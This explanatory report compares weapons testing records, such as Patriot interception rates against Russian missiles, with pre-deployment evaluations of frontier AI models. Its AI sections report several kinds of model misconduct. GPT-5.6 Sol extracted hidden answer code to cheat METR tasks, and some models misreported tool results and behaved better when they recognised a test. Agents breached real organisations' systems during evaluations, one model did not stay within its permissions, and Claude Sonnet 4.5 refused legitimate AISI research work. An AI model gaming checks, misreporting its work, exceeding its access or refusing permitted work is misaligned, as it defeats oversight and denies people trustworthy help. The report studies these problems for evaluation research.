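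Nothing about Excalibur's first months suggests that its tests had exaggerated what it could do without heavy jamming. But jamming was to be expected in a war against Russia, and GAO had warned about it in connection with the Tomahawk more than 25 years earlier. Testers could have measured how the shell's accuracy fell as jamming grew stronger, but even a good test would have needed repeating during the war, because they could not have known which methods the Russians would use or how soon.

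### Patriot against Russian ballistic missiles

Ukraine's Patriots first shot down a Russian Kinzhal, an air-launched ballistic missile, in the spring of 2023. Since then they have mainly faced the Kinzhal and the Iskander-M, a ground-launched missile with a range of about 500 kilometres. Both can manoeuvre sharply near the end of their flight, unlike a Scud, which swerved only when it broke up.

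Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine's Air Force explains why Patriot systems have become less effective* (2025) repeats the *Financial Times*'s finding that Ukraine intercepted 37% of ballistic missiles in August 2025 and 6% in September. The newspaper reported that Russia had probably altered its missiles to dive steeply or swerve at the end of an otherwise normal flight. Other people have counted interceptions over different periods:

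| Period | Intercepted | Rate | Who counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2022 to 24 October 2025 | 227 of 939 | 24% | Petro Ivaniuk, a Ukrainian researcher |
| January 2025 to the start of summer | 20 of 128 | 16% | Reported by RUSI |
| June to September 2025 | 67 of 179 | 37% | Reported by RUSI |
| 1 to 24 October 2025 | 14 of 78 | 18% | Reported by RUSI |
| November 2025, without one large attack | 20 of 58 | 34% | Radio Svoboda, from official data |
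| September to November 2026 | 26 of about 331 | 8% | Air Force's interceptions, outside estimate of launches |

The first four rows come from RUSI's *Iskander*, which notes that the American think tank CSIS confirmed Ivaniuk's data. The counts are not fully consistent across sources. RUSI gives 37% for the four months from June to September, while the *Financial Times* gives 37% for August alone and 6% for September. The German foundation Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung puts the rate at 40% to 50% for the summer and about 15% for October.

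None of these percentages is a kill probability, because the denominator includes missiles that no Patriot crew could have fired at. Ukraine had only six batteries by RUSI's count, and a missile aimed at an undefended town counts as a failure to intercept. Missile Matters' *What Happened to Ukraine's Ballistic Missile Defense?* points out that Ukraine would have to publish the number of interception attempts before anyone could judge the system properly.

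Radio Svoboda's *Чи витримає українська ППО тиск і удари російських ракет та дронів?* makes the same objection before giving its own rate for November 2025. That rate leaves out an attack on 8 November in which Russia fired 32 ballistic missiles, because the Air Force reported shooting down nine missiles without giving their types. Including the attack would lower the rate from 34% to between 22% and 32%.

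Interception also varied more between attacks than an average shows. Of the 345 attacks in Ivaniuk's data, Ukraine intercepted nothing in 273 and stopped all or most of the missiles in 18. In one attack in the summer of 2025, it shot down all eight Iskanders. If each missile had independently faced a 37% chance of interception, all eight would be shot down in about one in 2,600 attacks of that size. More likely, Ukraine had a battery with enough interceptors in the right place for some attacks and no battery there at all for others.

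RUSI tried to reduce this problem by looking only at places with a known Patriot launcher, such as Kyiv and Odesa. The rate still trended down there, and the best monthly rate in 2025 was 30%, around Odesa. This is better evidence of a real decline, but it does not show whether the launcher had missiles left or fired them.

The decline has several possible causes. A missile on a higher path falls more steeply and faster, which gives the defenders less time. The force available for a turn also grows with the square of speed, so a missile moving twice as fast can turn with four times the force. But RUSI doubts that this fully explains the decline, since PAC-3 has hit faster targets in tests. The older PAC-2 interceptors that Ukraine also uses may cope less well. RUSI also considers better decoys a plausible cause, though it has little direct evidence for them. In Ukrainska Pravda, the Ukrainian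 Air Force added that a single radar cannot detect missiles approaching from every direction, so a city needs several radars.

The US Defense Intelligence Agency reported that Ukraine was struggling to use Patriot consistently against the new manoeuvres, according to Kyiv Post. This is the strongest support for the adaptation argument, because the agency has access to secret data. But its report covers April to June 2025, before the relatively good results of the summer, so the manoeuvres may have made interception harder without being the main reason for the collapse in September.

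A shortage of interceptors lowers the interception rate even if each interceptor's kill probability stays the same. Missile Matters mentions a reported single-shot success rate of 60% to 70% before the decline. At 65%, if interceptors fail independently, firing two gives an 88% chance of stopping a missile, and firing three gives 96%. Ukrainian crews often fired two or three at first but later probably had to fire only one. The shortage had already begun by August 2025, so it does not easily explain the sudden fall in September either.

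By 2026, the supply of interceptors had become more important. A Bloomberg analysis of Ukrainian Air Force data, reported in Hindustan Times' *Ukraine's air shield depletes without US interceptors as Russia escalates attack*, found that interception rates broadly improved when new Patriot missiles arrived. On one night that July, Ukraine stopped none of 23 Iskander missiles.

The latest figure is 8%, for September to November 2026. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine intercepted only 8% of Russian ballistic missiles in recent months* (2026) explains that the Air Force reported 26 interceptions but not the number of launches. Frontline Data Lab, a research group that works from public information, estimated that there were 331. Only an enormous error in that estimate would bring the rate near that of the previous summer.

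Even a perfect interceptor could have produced the 8% rate if it were supplied in such small numbers, so the rate does not measure Patriot's quality. President Volodymyr Zelensky said that Ukraine was receiving 12 Patriot missiles a month from the United States and needed to intercept about 150 ballistic missiles a month (Taradiuk, 2026, *Ukraine receives 12 Patriot missiles per month from US, Zelensky says*). If each of the 12 destroyed a missile, they would stop 8% of the 150. The exact match is a coincidence, since Ukraine may have had older stocks and some deliveries were late.

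### Interception claims from the Middle East

Claimed interception rates in the Middle East have been much higher. During the June 2025 war between Israel and Iran, Israeli officials said that Israel had intercepted more than four-fifths of Iran's ballistic missiles. In the 2026 war, the Jewish Institute for National Security of America (JINSA), a think tank that favours close military ties between the United States and Israel, put the rate for Iranian projectiles at over 90%, according to Fox News' *More Than 90% of Iranian Missiles Intercepted*. An outsider would need radar and firing records from several countries to check JINSA's figure.

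The headline refers to missiles, but the article's text refers to projectiles, which seem to include drones. The difference could be large, because drones are slower and usually come in greater numbers. On 29 October 2025, Russia attacked Ukraine with more than 700 drones and missiles. Ukraine stopped 592 drones and 21 of 43 cruise missiles but none of the nine ballistic missiles, for an overall rate of about 87%. A combined rate near 90% can therefore include complete failure against the most dangerous weapons. The combined figure for the defense against Iran cannot rule out the same failure, though the Ukrainian example is not evidence that it happened.

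There are good reasons to expect a better rate than in Ukraine. The United States had moved extra batteries and aircraft to the region before the war, and several countries shared radar warnings. But each interception used up stock, and JINSA estimated that Bahrain had fired up to 87% of its Patriot missiles, and the United Arab Emirates and Kuwait about 75%. In August, Reuters' *Factbox-What is the Patriot missile system and why are supplies depleted worldwide?* (2026) reported that the wars in Ukraine and Iran had drained supplies around the world.

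Iran also changed its methods, moving from large barrages to smaller, more frequent attacks and using cluster warheads to hit more often, JINSA reported. By July it was combining drones with advanced ballistic missiles while American interceptors ran short, according to *Iran Has Figured Out How to Overwhelm U.S. Air Defenses* (Turse, 2026). The 90% figure may have been right for the weeks it covered, but it is a poor forecast for later months with fewer interceptors and different attacks.

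### The Pentagon's test office since 2025

Before 2025, the Pentagon's independent test office was preparing for opponents who adapt quickly. Its director, Schmidt, proposed in *Operational Test & Evaluation Considerations for Emerging Technologies* to evaluate weapons throughout their service lives, because their software and the threats against them keep changing. He also wanted to "eliminate failure on first use in combat". Excalibur would have met that goal because it failed only later, so the plan for continued testing was more relevant.

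On 28 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's testing office to shrink from 94 people to 46. Defense News' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) gives the new total as 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader. Hegseth also ended the office's use of contractors. He said an internal review had found functions that were redundant or not required by law, and that these slowed the delivery of weapons. He expected to save $300 million a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon's Independent Test Office* (2025).

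According to several unnamed sources in *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump's Pentagon* (Defense News, 2025), the cuts were also partly a response to the office's plan to oversee testing of Golden Dome, a $175 billion missile-defence project. Outsiders cannot confirm this motive. If the sources are right, the Pentagon weakened independent scrutiny of a kind of weapon whose reported performance has been disputed since 1991.

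Former officials disagreed about the effects of the cuts. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'*, some said that the Pentagon might field weapons faster but would lose critical, independent oversight. In Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office* (2025), former officials said that the office's second opinions might get worse but that safety might not suffer. The services kept running their own tests, but fewer people were left to question a test plan or dispute a score.

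Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2025) published a stronger objection that June. Warren, a Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, wrote to Hegseth that the decision would lead to service members' deaths and waste money. *Follow up letter to the Department of Defense on weapons testing* named one programme that the testing office no longer oversaw, the Army's new long-range assault aircraft, which is to replace part of the Black Hawk helicopter fleet. Her prediction about deaths is still hard to check, because a weapon that received less scrutiny in 2025 may not be used in combat for years.

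## How well evaluations of frontier AI predict behaviour in use, 2025 and 2026

Developers of frontier AI evaluate their models before release, and some also give early access to outside testers, such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, and METR, an American non-profit. The evaluations support claims about capability (what a model can do, such as finding a security flaw in a program) and propensity (what it tends to do, such as how often it tells users that it has finished a task when it hasn't).

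Capabilities and propensities need different evidence. One clear success shows that a model has a capability. A failed attempt proves less, because the testers may have used a poor prompt or left out a tool that a determined user would add. A propensity is a rate, so testers need a sample of situations that resembles real use. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of catastrophic risks, adds that proof of a capability is little guide to when a model will use it, how reliably it will succeed, or whether the conditions of its use would let it do harm.

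*Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which the UK's AI Safety Institute (AISI) published before changing its name in February 2025, describes four main methods. In automated tests, a model answers many questions and another model grades the answers. In agent tests, the model gets tools and has to complete a task with many steps. In red teaming, experts try to get dangerous help from the model or break its safeguards. In uplift studies, researchers compare people who use the model with people who use only existing tools, such as internet search.

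Automated tests take a few days, while a full round of testing with experts can take several weeks. AISI therefore planned to start with automated tests and bring in experts only if those tests found something worrying. This saves time before a release, but if the automated tests miss a dangerous capability, experts may never examine it. AISI said it did not know how well automated tests could stand in for expert testing. It also thought the science was too young for evaluators to certify a model as safe.

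### The evaluation gap

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, uses the term "evaluation gap" for the difference between models' performance in pre-deployment evaluations and in the real world. It gives three main reasons for the gap.

Many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) do not measure the ability they are meant to. A model can often answer a multiple-choice question correctly by using a shortcut that would be useless elsewhere. Even a sound benchmark may not predict behaviour in use. In one study, researchers trained models to sound warmer, and the models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, although their benchmark scores hardly changed. Testers also cannot think of every way a model might fail. Some models refused a harmful request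 but complied when a user rephrased it in the past tense.

Benchmark scores can be too high or too low. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, argue that testers should read the record of what an agent did instead of only counting passes and failures. Reading these records has exposed agents finding the answers to security exercises on blogs, which inflates scores, and a grading bug that made one set of software tests underestimate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16%.

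A correct score can still fail to predict how well a model performs in use. SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark, consists of real software problems, and a solution passes if it satisfies automatic checks. Kirgis and colleagues cite a 2026 finding that the people who maintain the software would reject half of the solutions that pass. If a model passes 80% of such tasks, perhaps 40% of its solutions are good enough to use.

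### Forecasting behaviour by simulating a release

Few studies measure the gap by making a numerical forecast before a release and checking it afterwards. The most detailed comes from OpenAI. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, forecast how often a new model would misbehave in ChatGPT and then measured how often it did. Their method has five steps:

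1. Take a random sample of recent conversations between users and an existing model, with identifying details removed.
2. Cut off each conversation after one of the user's messages, and have the unreleased model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed before.
4. Have another model grade the replies for each listed kind of misbehaviour, and use the share of bad replies as the forecast.
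5. After the release, apply the same grading to real conversations with the new model.

The researchers used about 1.3 million conversations from four versions of GPT-5, dating from August 2025 to March 2026. Their forecasts for the earlier versions were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, they registered their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. They then improved the method and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the results. The final forecasts were therefore blind, but not made entirely before the release.

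They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Six of them show how much the quality of the forecasts varied. The rates are per 100,000 replies:

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing the results of tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Asking needless questions instead of doing the task | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
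| Presenting as true what its own reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for tool results was very accurate. It correctly predicted that the rate would triple, which nobody could have learned from GPT-5.2's record. The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had done a search. The real rate was 21 times the forecast. The error would have been only a factor of 3.2 if the forecast had assumed that GPT-5.4 would do this as often as GPT-5.2 did.

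Five of the 20 forecasts were wrong by more than a factor of two, and all five were too low. Low forecasts are the worse error in a safety test, because a developer who relies on them will release a model that misbehaves more than expected.

Williams and colleagues report a correlation of 0.91 between predicted and real rates, on a logarithmic scale, across 60 forecasts for three models. This is less impressive than it sounds, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others, and so even a forecast of no change will correlate well with the results. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts and GPT-5.2's old rates both have a correlation of roughly 0.87 with the real rates.

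In a stricter test that the researchers had registered in advance, their forecasts did not beat the assumption that rates would stay the same. The simulation was more accurate than that assumption for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average score was no better (p = 0.66). It was more accurate in 8 of the 11 cases where the rate had changed by at least half, but a developer doesn't know before the release which rates will change.

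### Comparison with OpenAI's usual tests

The simulation did predict better than one of OpenAI's standard evaluations, which reuses prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Where a rate changed by at least half, the simulation correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases, and the standard evaluation did so in 7. Three of the simulation's five extra correct predictions concerned extremist content. The standard evaluation had found no unsafe replies on that subject from any of the models, so it could not predict a change in either direction. In the other ten cases, the simulation was right in nine and the standard evaluation in seven.

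A developer cannot read the rate of misbehaviour in use directly from a model's score on the standard evaluation. This is a real weakness but not a surprising one, because testers choose the prompts for their difficulty. The score measures how the model copes with difficult prompts, which are not a fair sample of what users type.

The comparison also became less favourable to the simulation when the researchers corrected an error they found after seeing the results. The correction raised the p-value for the accuracy of the predicted rates from 0.006 to 0.047. The researchers disclosed the correction and no longer treat the result as a confirmed prediction.

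### Where the forecasting errors came from

A forecast can fail because users start talking about different things, or because the simulation differs from the real service. To separate the two causes, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own release. The worst errors remained even though the users' messages were now typical of real use, so those errors came mostly from the simulation. Without the simulation problem, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the cause was a technical difference between their system and the one that serves ChatGPT's users. They have since fixed it, but they need new forecasts to find out whether the fix worked.

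Rare failures are harder to detect. The researchers calculated that their sample of about 700,000 conversations could reliably reveal a new kind of misbehaviour only if it occurred in at least one reply in 35,000. A simulation of a million conversations has about a 10% chance of including a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million. Testers still need difficult, artificial prompts to find such failures, although these prompts cannot show how often the failures will happen.

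The study also could not fully check its own scoring, because the same AI grader judged the replies before and after the release. If the grader overlooked some kind of deception both times, both figures would be too low and the forecast would still look accurate.

All the researchers work for OpenAI, and outsiders cannot obtain the private conversations. As a partial substitute, the team tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat, compared with 1.75 with the private conversations. Forecasts based on WildChat correctly predicted which of two models would do better about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Independent testers could therefore make a rough forecast without OpenAI's data.

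### Models that use tools

The forecasts for ChatGPT covered one reply at a time. An agent may take hundreds of steps, reading files, running programs and sending requests over a network, and each result affects what it does next. To simulate this faithfully, testers would have to recreate every file and service as it was at the time. Letting an unreleased model use the real ones would risk the harm the test is meant to prevent.

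In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during tests, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

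Williams and colleagues instead had a second model simulate the results that the agent's tools would have returned. They used about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. The second model could look at the original session, a copy of the software from that time, and past results from similar requests. It could also read from network services but not change them.

To test how realistic the simulation was, the researchers showed GPT-5.4 a real continuation of a session and a simulated one, and asked which was real. If the simulation were perfect, GPT-5.4 would choose wrongly half the time. It chose wrongly 11.6% of the time without the extra information and 49.5% of the time with all of it.

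This is a large improvement, but GPT-5.4 also produced the simulated results, so it may have overlooked its own mistakes. A continuation that looks real can also give a wrong estimate of how often an agent will misbehave. The method is most useful when the new model works much as the old one did. The old session helps little when the new model takes a very different approach, which is when a developer most needs a forecast.

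### A laboratory trial with novices

A model's usefulness also depends on the person using it. By 2025, frontier models were outscoring experts on written tests of biological knowledge and laboratory planning, which raised the fear that they could help untrained people acquire dangerous skills. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested that possibility in a real laboratory.

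The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The participants worked without human guidance in 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025, on tasks that stood in for the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the safety filters that might have blocked their answers.

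Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). So few people finished that the trial could not measure the effect precisely. The 95% confidence interval for the completion rate with AI runs from a quarter of the rate without it to 2.6 times that rate. A trial of this size had less than an even chance of detecting a doubling.

Other results were more favourable to AI. In the cell culture task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the others. The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison.

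The participants' records suggest why high test scores did not lead to more success. The models gave people usable instructions for routine procedures but often supplied wrong genetic sequences in a task that required them. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to think it had helped them less, while people without it grew more convinced it would have helped.

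The trial used models from the middle of 2025, so its results should not reassure anyone about later, more capable models. The results do show that a written test of a model's knowledge poorly predicts what a novice can do with that knowledge.

### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol whose result depended almost entirely on a scoring rule. METR gives a model software tasks and measures its "50% time horizon", the length of task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. A task's length is the time that skilled people need to do it.

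GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a method that the task forbids. In one case, the model extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model that it had tested with the same setup. Its estimate of the time horizon depends on what it does with those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
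|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although the model and its answers are the same. Each rule for counting cheating measures something different, just as officials changed what their success rates measured by leaving out some missile tests. Counting cheating as failure shows how often the model does the work as instructed. It may underestimate capability, because a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to do it honestly. Counting cheating as success shows how often the model gets a passing result by any means, but stealing an answer doesn't show that the model could do the work when there is no answer to steal.

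Leaving out the attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that only five of METR's 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or more. METR considers none of the three numbers a robust measurement.

METR's test did not produce a usable number for GPT-5.6 Sol, but METR still concluded that the model was not far ahead of other leading models in software and research tasks. It based this on the general trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores that OpenAI had provided.

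OpenAI also had to approve METR's report before publication because it drew on confidential information. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on non-public information, and METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### Models that recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is probably testing it. Researchers measure it by asking a model whether a transcript comes from a test, or by counting how often a model raises the possibility unprompted. Neither measurement requires a view on whether the model is conscious.

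Most tests are easy to recognise. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to judge transcripts of its own work, it classified at least 98.9% of those from each group of standard evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. It seems to have relied mainly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. It classified transcripts from the simulated release as tests about as often as real conversations, which is a strong argument for starting with messages from real users.

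In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tried to make a more difficult kind of test realistic. They gave four models the role of research assistant in a simulated AI company and watched for sabotage of safety research. They found no confirmed sabotage, although Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 often openly refused to help.

Souly and colleagues copied the tools and working habits of a real coding assistant. When the simulated tasks were ordinary, the models could hardly tell them from real work. The best model was right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But the models could still pick out the sabotage scenarios, because the tasks were unusually sensitive. More realistic tools cannot solve this problem, because a test of how a model behaves in a dangerous situation has to include one. Souly and colleagues point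 out that the test may still be valid if a model would be just as suspicious of such a task in real use.

When reasoning before it acted, Sonnet 4.5 also mentioned unprompted that it might be being tested in 36% of cases, and the early Opus 4.5 did so in 17%. OpenAI's GPT-5 never did, but AISI could not read its full reasoning, so this is weak evidence that it did not consider the possibility.

An experiment by OpenAI and the evaluation organisation Apollo Research suggests that recognising a test can change what a model does (summarised in Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, *The Evaluation Differential*, 2026). The model took more hidden, forbidden actions when the experimenters suppressed its reasoning about its situation, and fewer when they added reasoning about being in a test. A model may therefore behave better in a test than in use, at least for conduct that testers would disapprove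 of.

In the paper's hypothetical example, a model schemes in 5% of tests, and its developer considers anything up to 10% acceptable. If recognising the tests lowers the rate by 20 percentage points, the model would scheme 25% of the time in use. Running the same test a thousand more times would measure the 5% more precisely but would not reveal the 25%. Testers need to compare how the model behaves in situations that look like tests with how it behaves in situations that look like ordinary use.

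Evaluation awareness weakens evidence that a model is safe more than evidence that it has a dangerous capability. A model that does something dangerous in a test can do it, whether or not it recognised the test. But a model with a clean record may still be dangerous. Souly and colleagues concede that they might miss a model that sabotages research only when it is confident that nobody will catch it.

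However, some evidence from outside the simulation supports the finding about refusals. Sonnet 4.5 twice refused to help AISI's researchers with their real work, once when they asked it to format text describing the test scenarios. Two cases are too few to estimate a rate, but they show that the behaviour also occurred outside the test.

METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI's monitoring had caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating and hiding misconduct, because this suggests that the monitoring would also catch something worse. METR would worry more if a later model seemed much better behaved, because the model might only have learned to avoid detection. This argument has some merit, but it makes good results hard to interpret, since a model that really had improved would look the same. METR thinks that outsiders could tell the two apart only with deep access to a developer's internal systems, which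 an ordinary pre-deployment evaluation does not provide.

### Releases that tests changed

Developers act on test results despite these weaknesses. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices in making biological weapons. The laboratory trial's estimate was too imprecise to exclude a substantial benefit, so it does not show that adding the safeguards was a mistake, and the companies had to decide before such evidence existed.

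In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of internal safety tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). It had planned to release the model to the public in October. The model had not reliably stayed within its permissions. This was a problem of propensity, which is harder to measure than capability, but OpenAI still considered the evidence strong enough to give up the planned release.

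That decision also prevents anyone from checking the test against public use. If GPT-6.1 Astra would have behaved well with ordinary users, the result was a false alarm, and OpenAI will not find out. A developer that withholds every model with bad test results can compare tests with use only for the models that did well. It may learn how often its tests miss a problem, but not how often they report one that would never have appeared in use.

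## What the weapons record implies for trusting AI evaluations

The argument from missiles to AI models has three premises:

1. Weapons tests misled people when the conditions, users, scoring or opponents in the test differed from those in combat.
2. Pre-deployment evaluations of AI models differ from ordinary use in the same four respects.
3. Differences that misled people about weapons will probably mislead them about AI models too.

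If all three are true, people should give an AI evaluation less weight until someone has checked its predictions against the model's behaviour in use.

Nobody seems to have published the full argument from missile kill rates to AI evaluations. It is an inference from two separate records, and specialists have not debated it as a whole. *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (Pistillo and Stix, 2025), written for Apollo Research, comes closest. It recommends that American defence and intelligence agencies put frontier models through developmental and then operational tests. It borrows this procedure from the military but does not examine how well the military's past tests predicted performance in war.

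Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that AI models in military use should meet the same safety standards as other defence systems, but they mention Vietnam only in passing. A Space Force officer writing in Breaking Defense (2023) draws lessons for AI from military flight testing. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* begins with Patriot's attacks on friendly aircraft in 2003, but it covers military systems for tasks such as identifying targets, not general-purpose models.

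### Are the famous failures typical?

The Sparrow and the Patriot became famous because they did badly. Suppose analysts write about every weapon with a large gap between test and combat performance, but only one in ten of the others. If half of the weapons they write about have a large gap, only about 9% of all weapons do.

The true share may well be low. According to the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), the Air Force's test processes have worked well for most of its weapon systems over the past 70 years. The study gives no figures for this, and nobody seems to have compared test and combat results for a representative sample of weapons.

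Collecting more failures does not solve the problem. An article from the Naval Submarine League describes unreliable British mines in the First World War and terrible German and American torpedoes early in the Second, and attributes the failures to inadequate peacetime testing. These cases show that the gap is not limited to missiles or to the United States, but the author chose them because they were failures. After the war, the U.S. Navy built expensive ranges to test its torpedoes realistically. When the article appeared, American crews had not fired a torpedo in combat for more than half a century, so there was no recent record to compare with the better tests.

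The record also leaves out some successes of testing, because a weapon kept out of combat by bad test results can't be included in a comparison of tests with combat. The Pentagon cancelled the Sergeant York, an Army anti-aircraft gun, after what POGO's *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk* calls "embarrassing test failures".

Choosing a design by its test score also tends to make that score overstate how well the design will perform in use. Suppose engineers test ten designs with ten shots each, and every design has a true success rate of 50%. On average, the best scorer will hit about 7.4 times out of ten by luck. If the engineers choose that design and quote its test score, it will seem to get worse in use. A developer who picks the best of ten versions of a model by its score on one small test will make the same mistake, although a second test with new questions would reveal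 it.

The selected cases still support a weaker version of the first premise. Even an unrepresentative sample can show that a clock fault may stay hidden if testers never run the system for 20 hours. The cases show where to look for a gap, but not how large a gap to expect. For example, the fall in the Sparrow's hit rate from 71% to 8% does not justify reducing an AI model's score by the same proportion.

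### How closely AI evaluations resemble weapons tests

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) lists three requirements for inferring a model's behaviour in use from a test. The sample must be large enough to separate a real effect from noise. The test inputs must represent those the model will receive in use. And a good result must reflect a general property of the model, not just its having learned to pass the test. The Sparrow firings at drones flying high and straight would have failed the second requirement however many missiles the testers had fired.

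AI evaluations often have the same weakness. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a medical study in which models with strong benchmark scores still gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers in a set of more than 300,000 real interactions.

Testers also have to assume a particular kind of user or attacker, much as the Navy's analysts assumed a bomber. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) makes this point about the three main ways of testing for misuse, automated tests, expert red teaming and trials with human participants. One automated test, made up of 322 questions by PhD-level virologists about practical laboratory work, measures what the model knows but not what an attacker could do with its answers. A trial with novices is weak evidence of what a trained biologist could do with months to spare.

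Real attackers keep working after a model is released. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) cites a report by the security company CrowdStrike that attackers inserted malicious prompts into AI tools at more than 90 organisations during 2025. Scoring can also be as unsettled as it was for Patriot. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 to over 270 hours, depending on how METR counted cheating.

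The second premise therefore holds for the kinds of difference, but not necessarily for the size of the resulting error. In OpenAI's simulated release, 15 of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4 were within a factor of two of the real rate. Most of the errors were much smaller than the Sparrow's factor of nine, although the worst was a factor of 21. However, OpenAI's researchers had designed the simulation to resemble real use, and most evaluations are not designed that way.

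### Which errors are dangerous

Giving every evaluation less weight would be too simple, because the dangerous direction of error depends on what the test measures:

| What the test measures | If the result is too high | If the result is too low |
|---|---|---|
| A missile's kill probability | Crews rely on a weapon that fails them | Commanders leave a good weapon unused |
| A model's useful capability | Users rely on work that is wrong | Users pass over a helpful model |
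| A model's dangerous capability | The developer adds unnecessary safeguards | The developer releases the model without enough safeguards |
| How reliably a model behaves safely | The developer releases a model that misbehaves | The developer delays a model that would have behaved well |

A test that understates a dangerous capability is riskier than one that overstates it, because overstatement errs on the side of caution. A developer that discounts a warning that its model could help novices make a biological weapon may leave out safeguards the model needs. The argument from weapons is a much stronger reason to doubt a reassuring result, such as a low score for dangerous capability or a clean record in a safety test, than to doubt an alarming one.

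The weapons record can't show whether a test of dangerous capability will overstate or understate what an AI model can do. Missile tests were mostly easier than combat, so they overstated how well the missiles would work. A written biology exam is also easier than laboratory work, and the trial with novices suggests that high scores had overstated how much help 2025 models could give. But testers have only days or weeks to find out what a model can do, while attackers have as long as it stays available and can share what they learn, which would make the test result too low.

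Caution can also cause harm. No Iraqi aircraft flew during the 2003 war, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing*, so every time a Patriot crew shot down an aircraft, it was responding to a false alarm.

False alarms are common when the danger is rare. Suppose one model in 100 has a certain dangerous capability, and a test flags 95% of the models that have it and 10% of those that don't. Only about 9% of the flagged models will have the capability. A developer can accept that many false alarms if the response is to add a simple filter, but less easily if it is to withhold a useful model.

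### Reasons to trust AI tests more than missile tests

The National Academies committee warns that AI is different from missiles and aircraft, which the Air Force has decades of experience in testing. Some of the differences favour AI, starting with the low cost of repeating a test. Khlaaf and Myers West describe a scale that engineers use for safety-critical systems, with four levels based on how often a safety function may fail when needed. The last column below shows how many trials without a failure would establish each limit at 95% confidence:

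| Safety integrity level | Highest acceptable failure rate | Trials needed without a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 29 |
| 2 | 1% | 299 |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 4 | 0.01% | 29,956 |

No missile programme could afford as many live firings as the last two rows require, but an AI developer can give a model 30,000 prompts as long as software can grade the answers.

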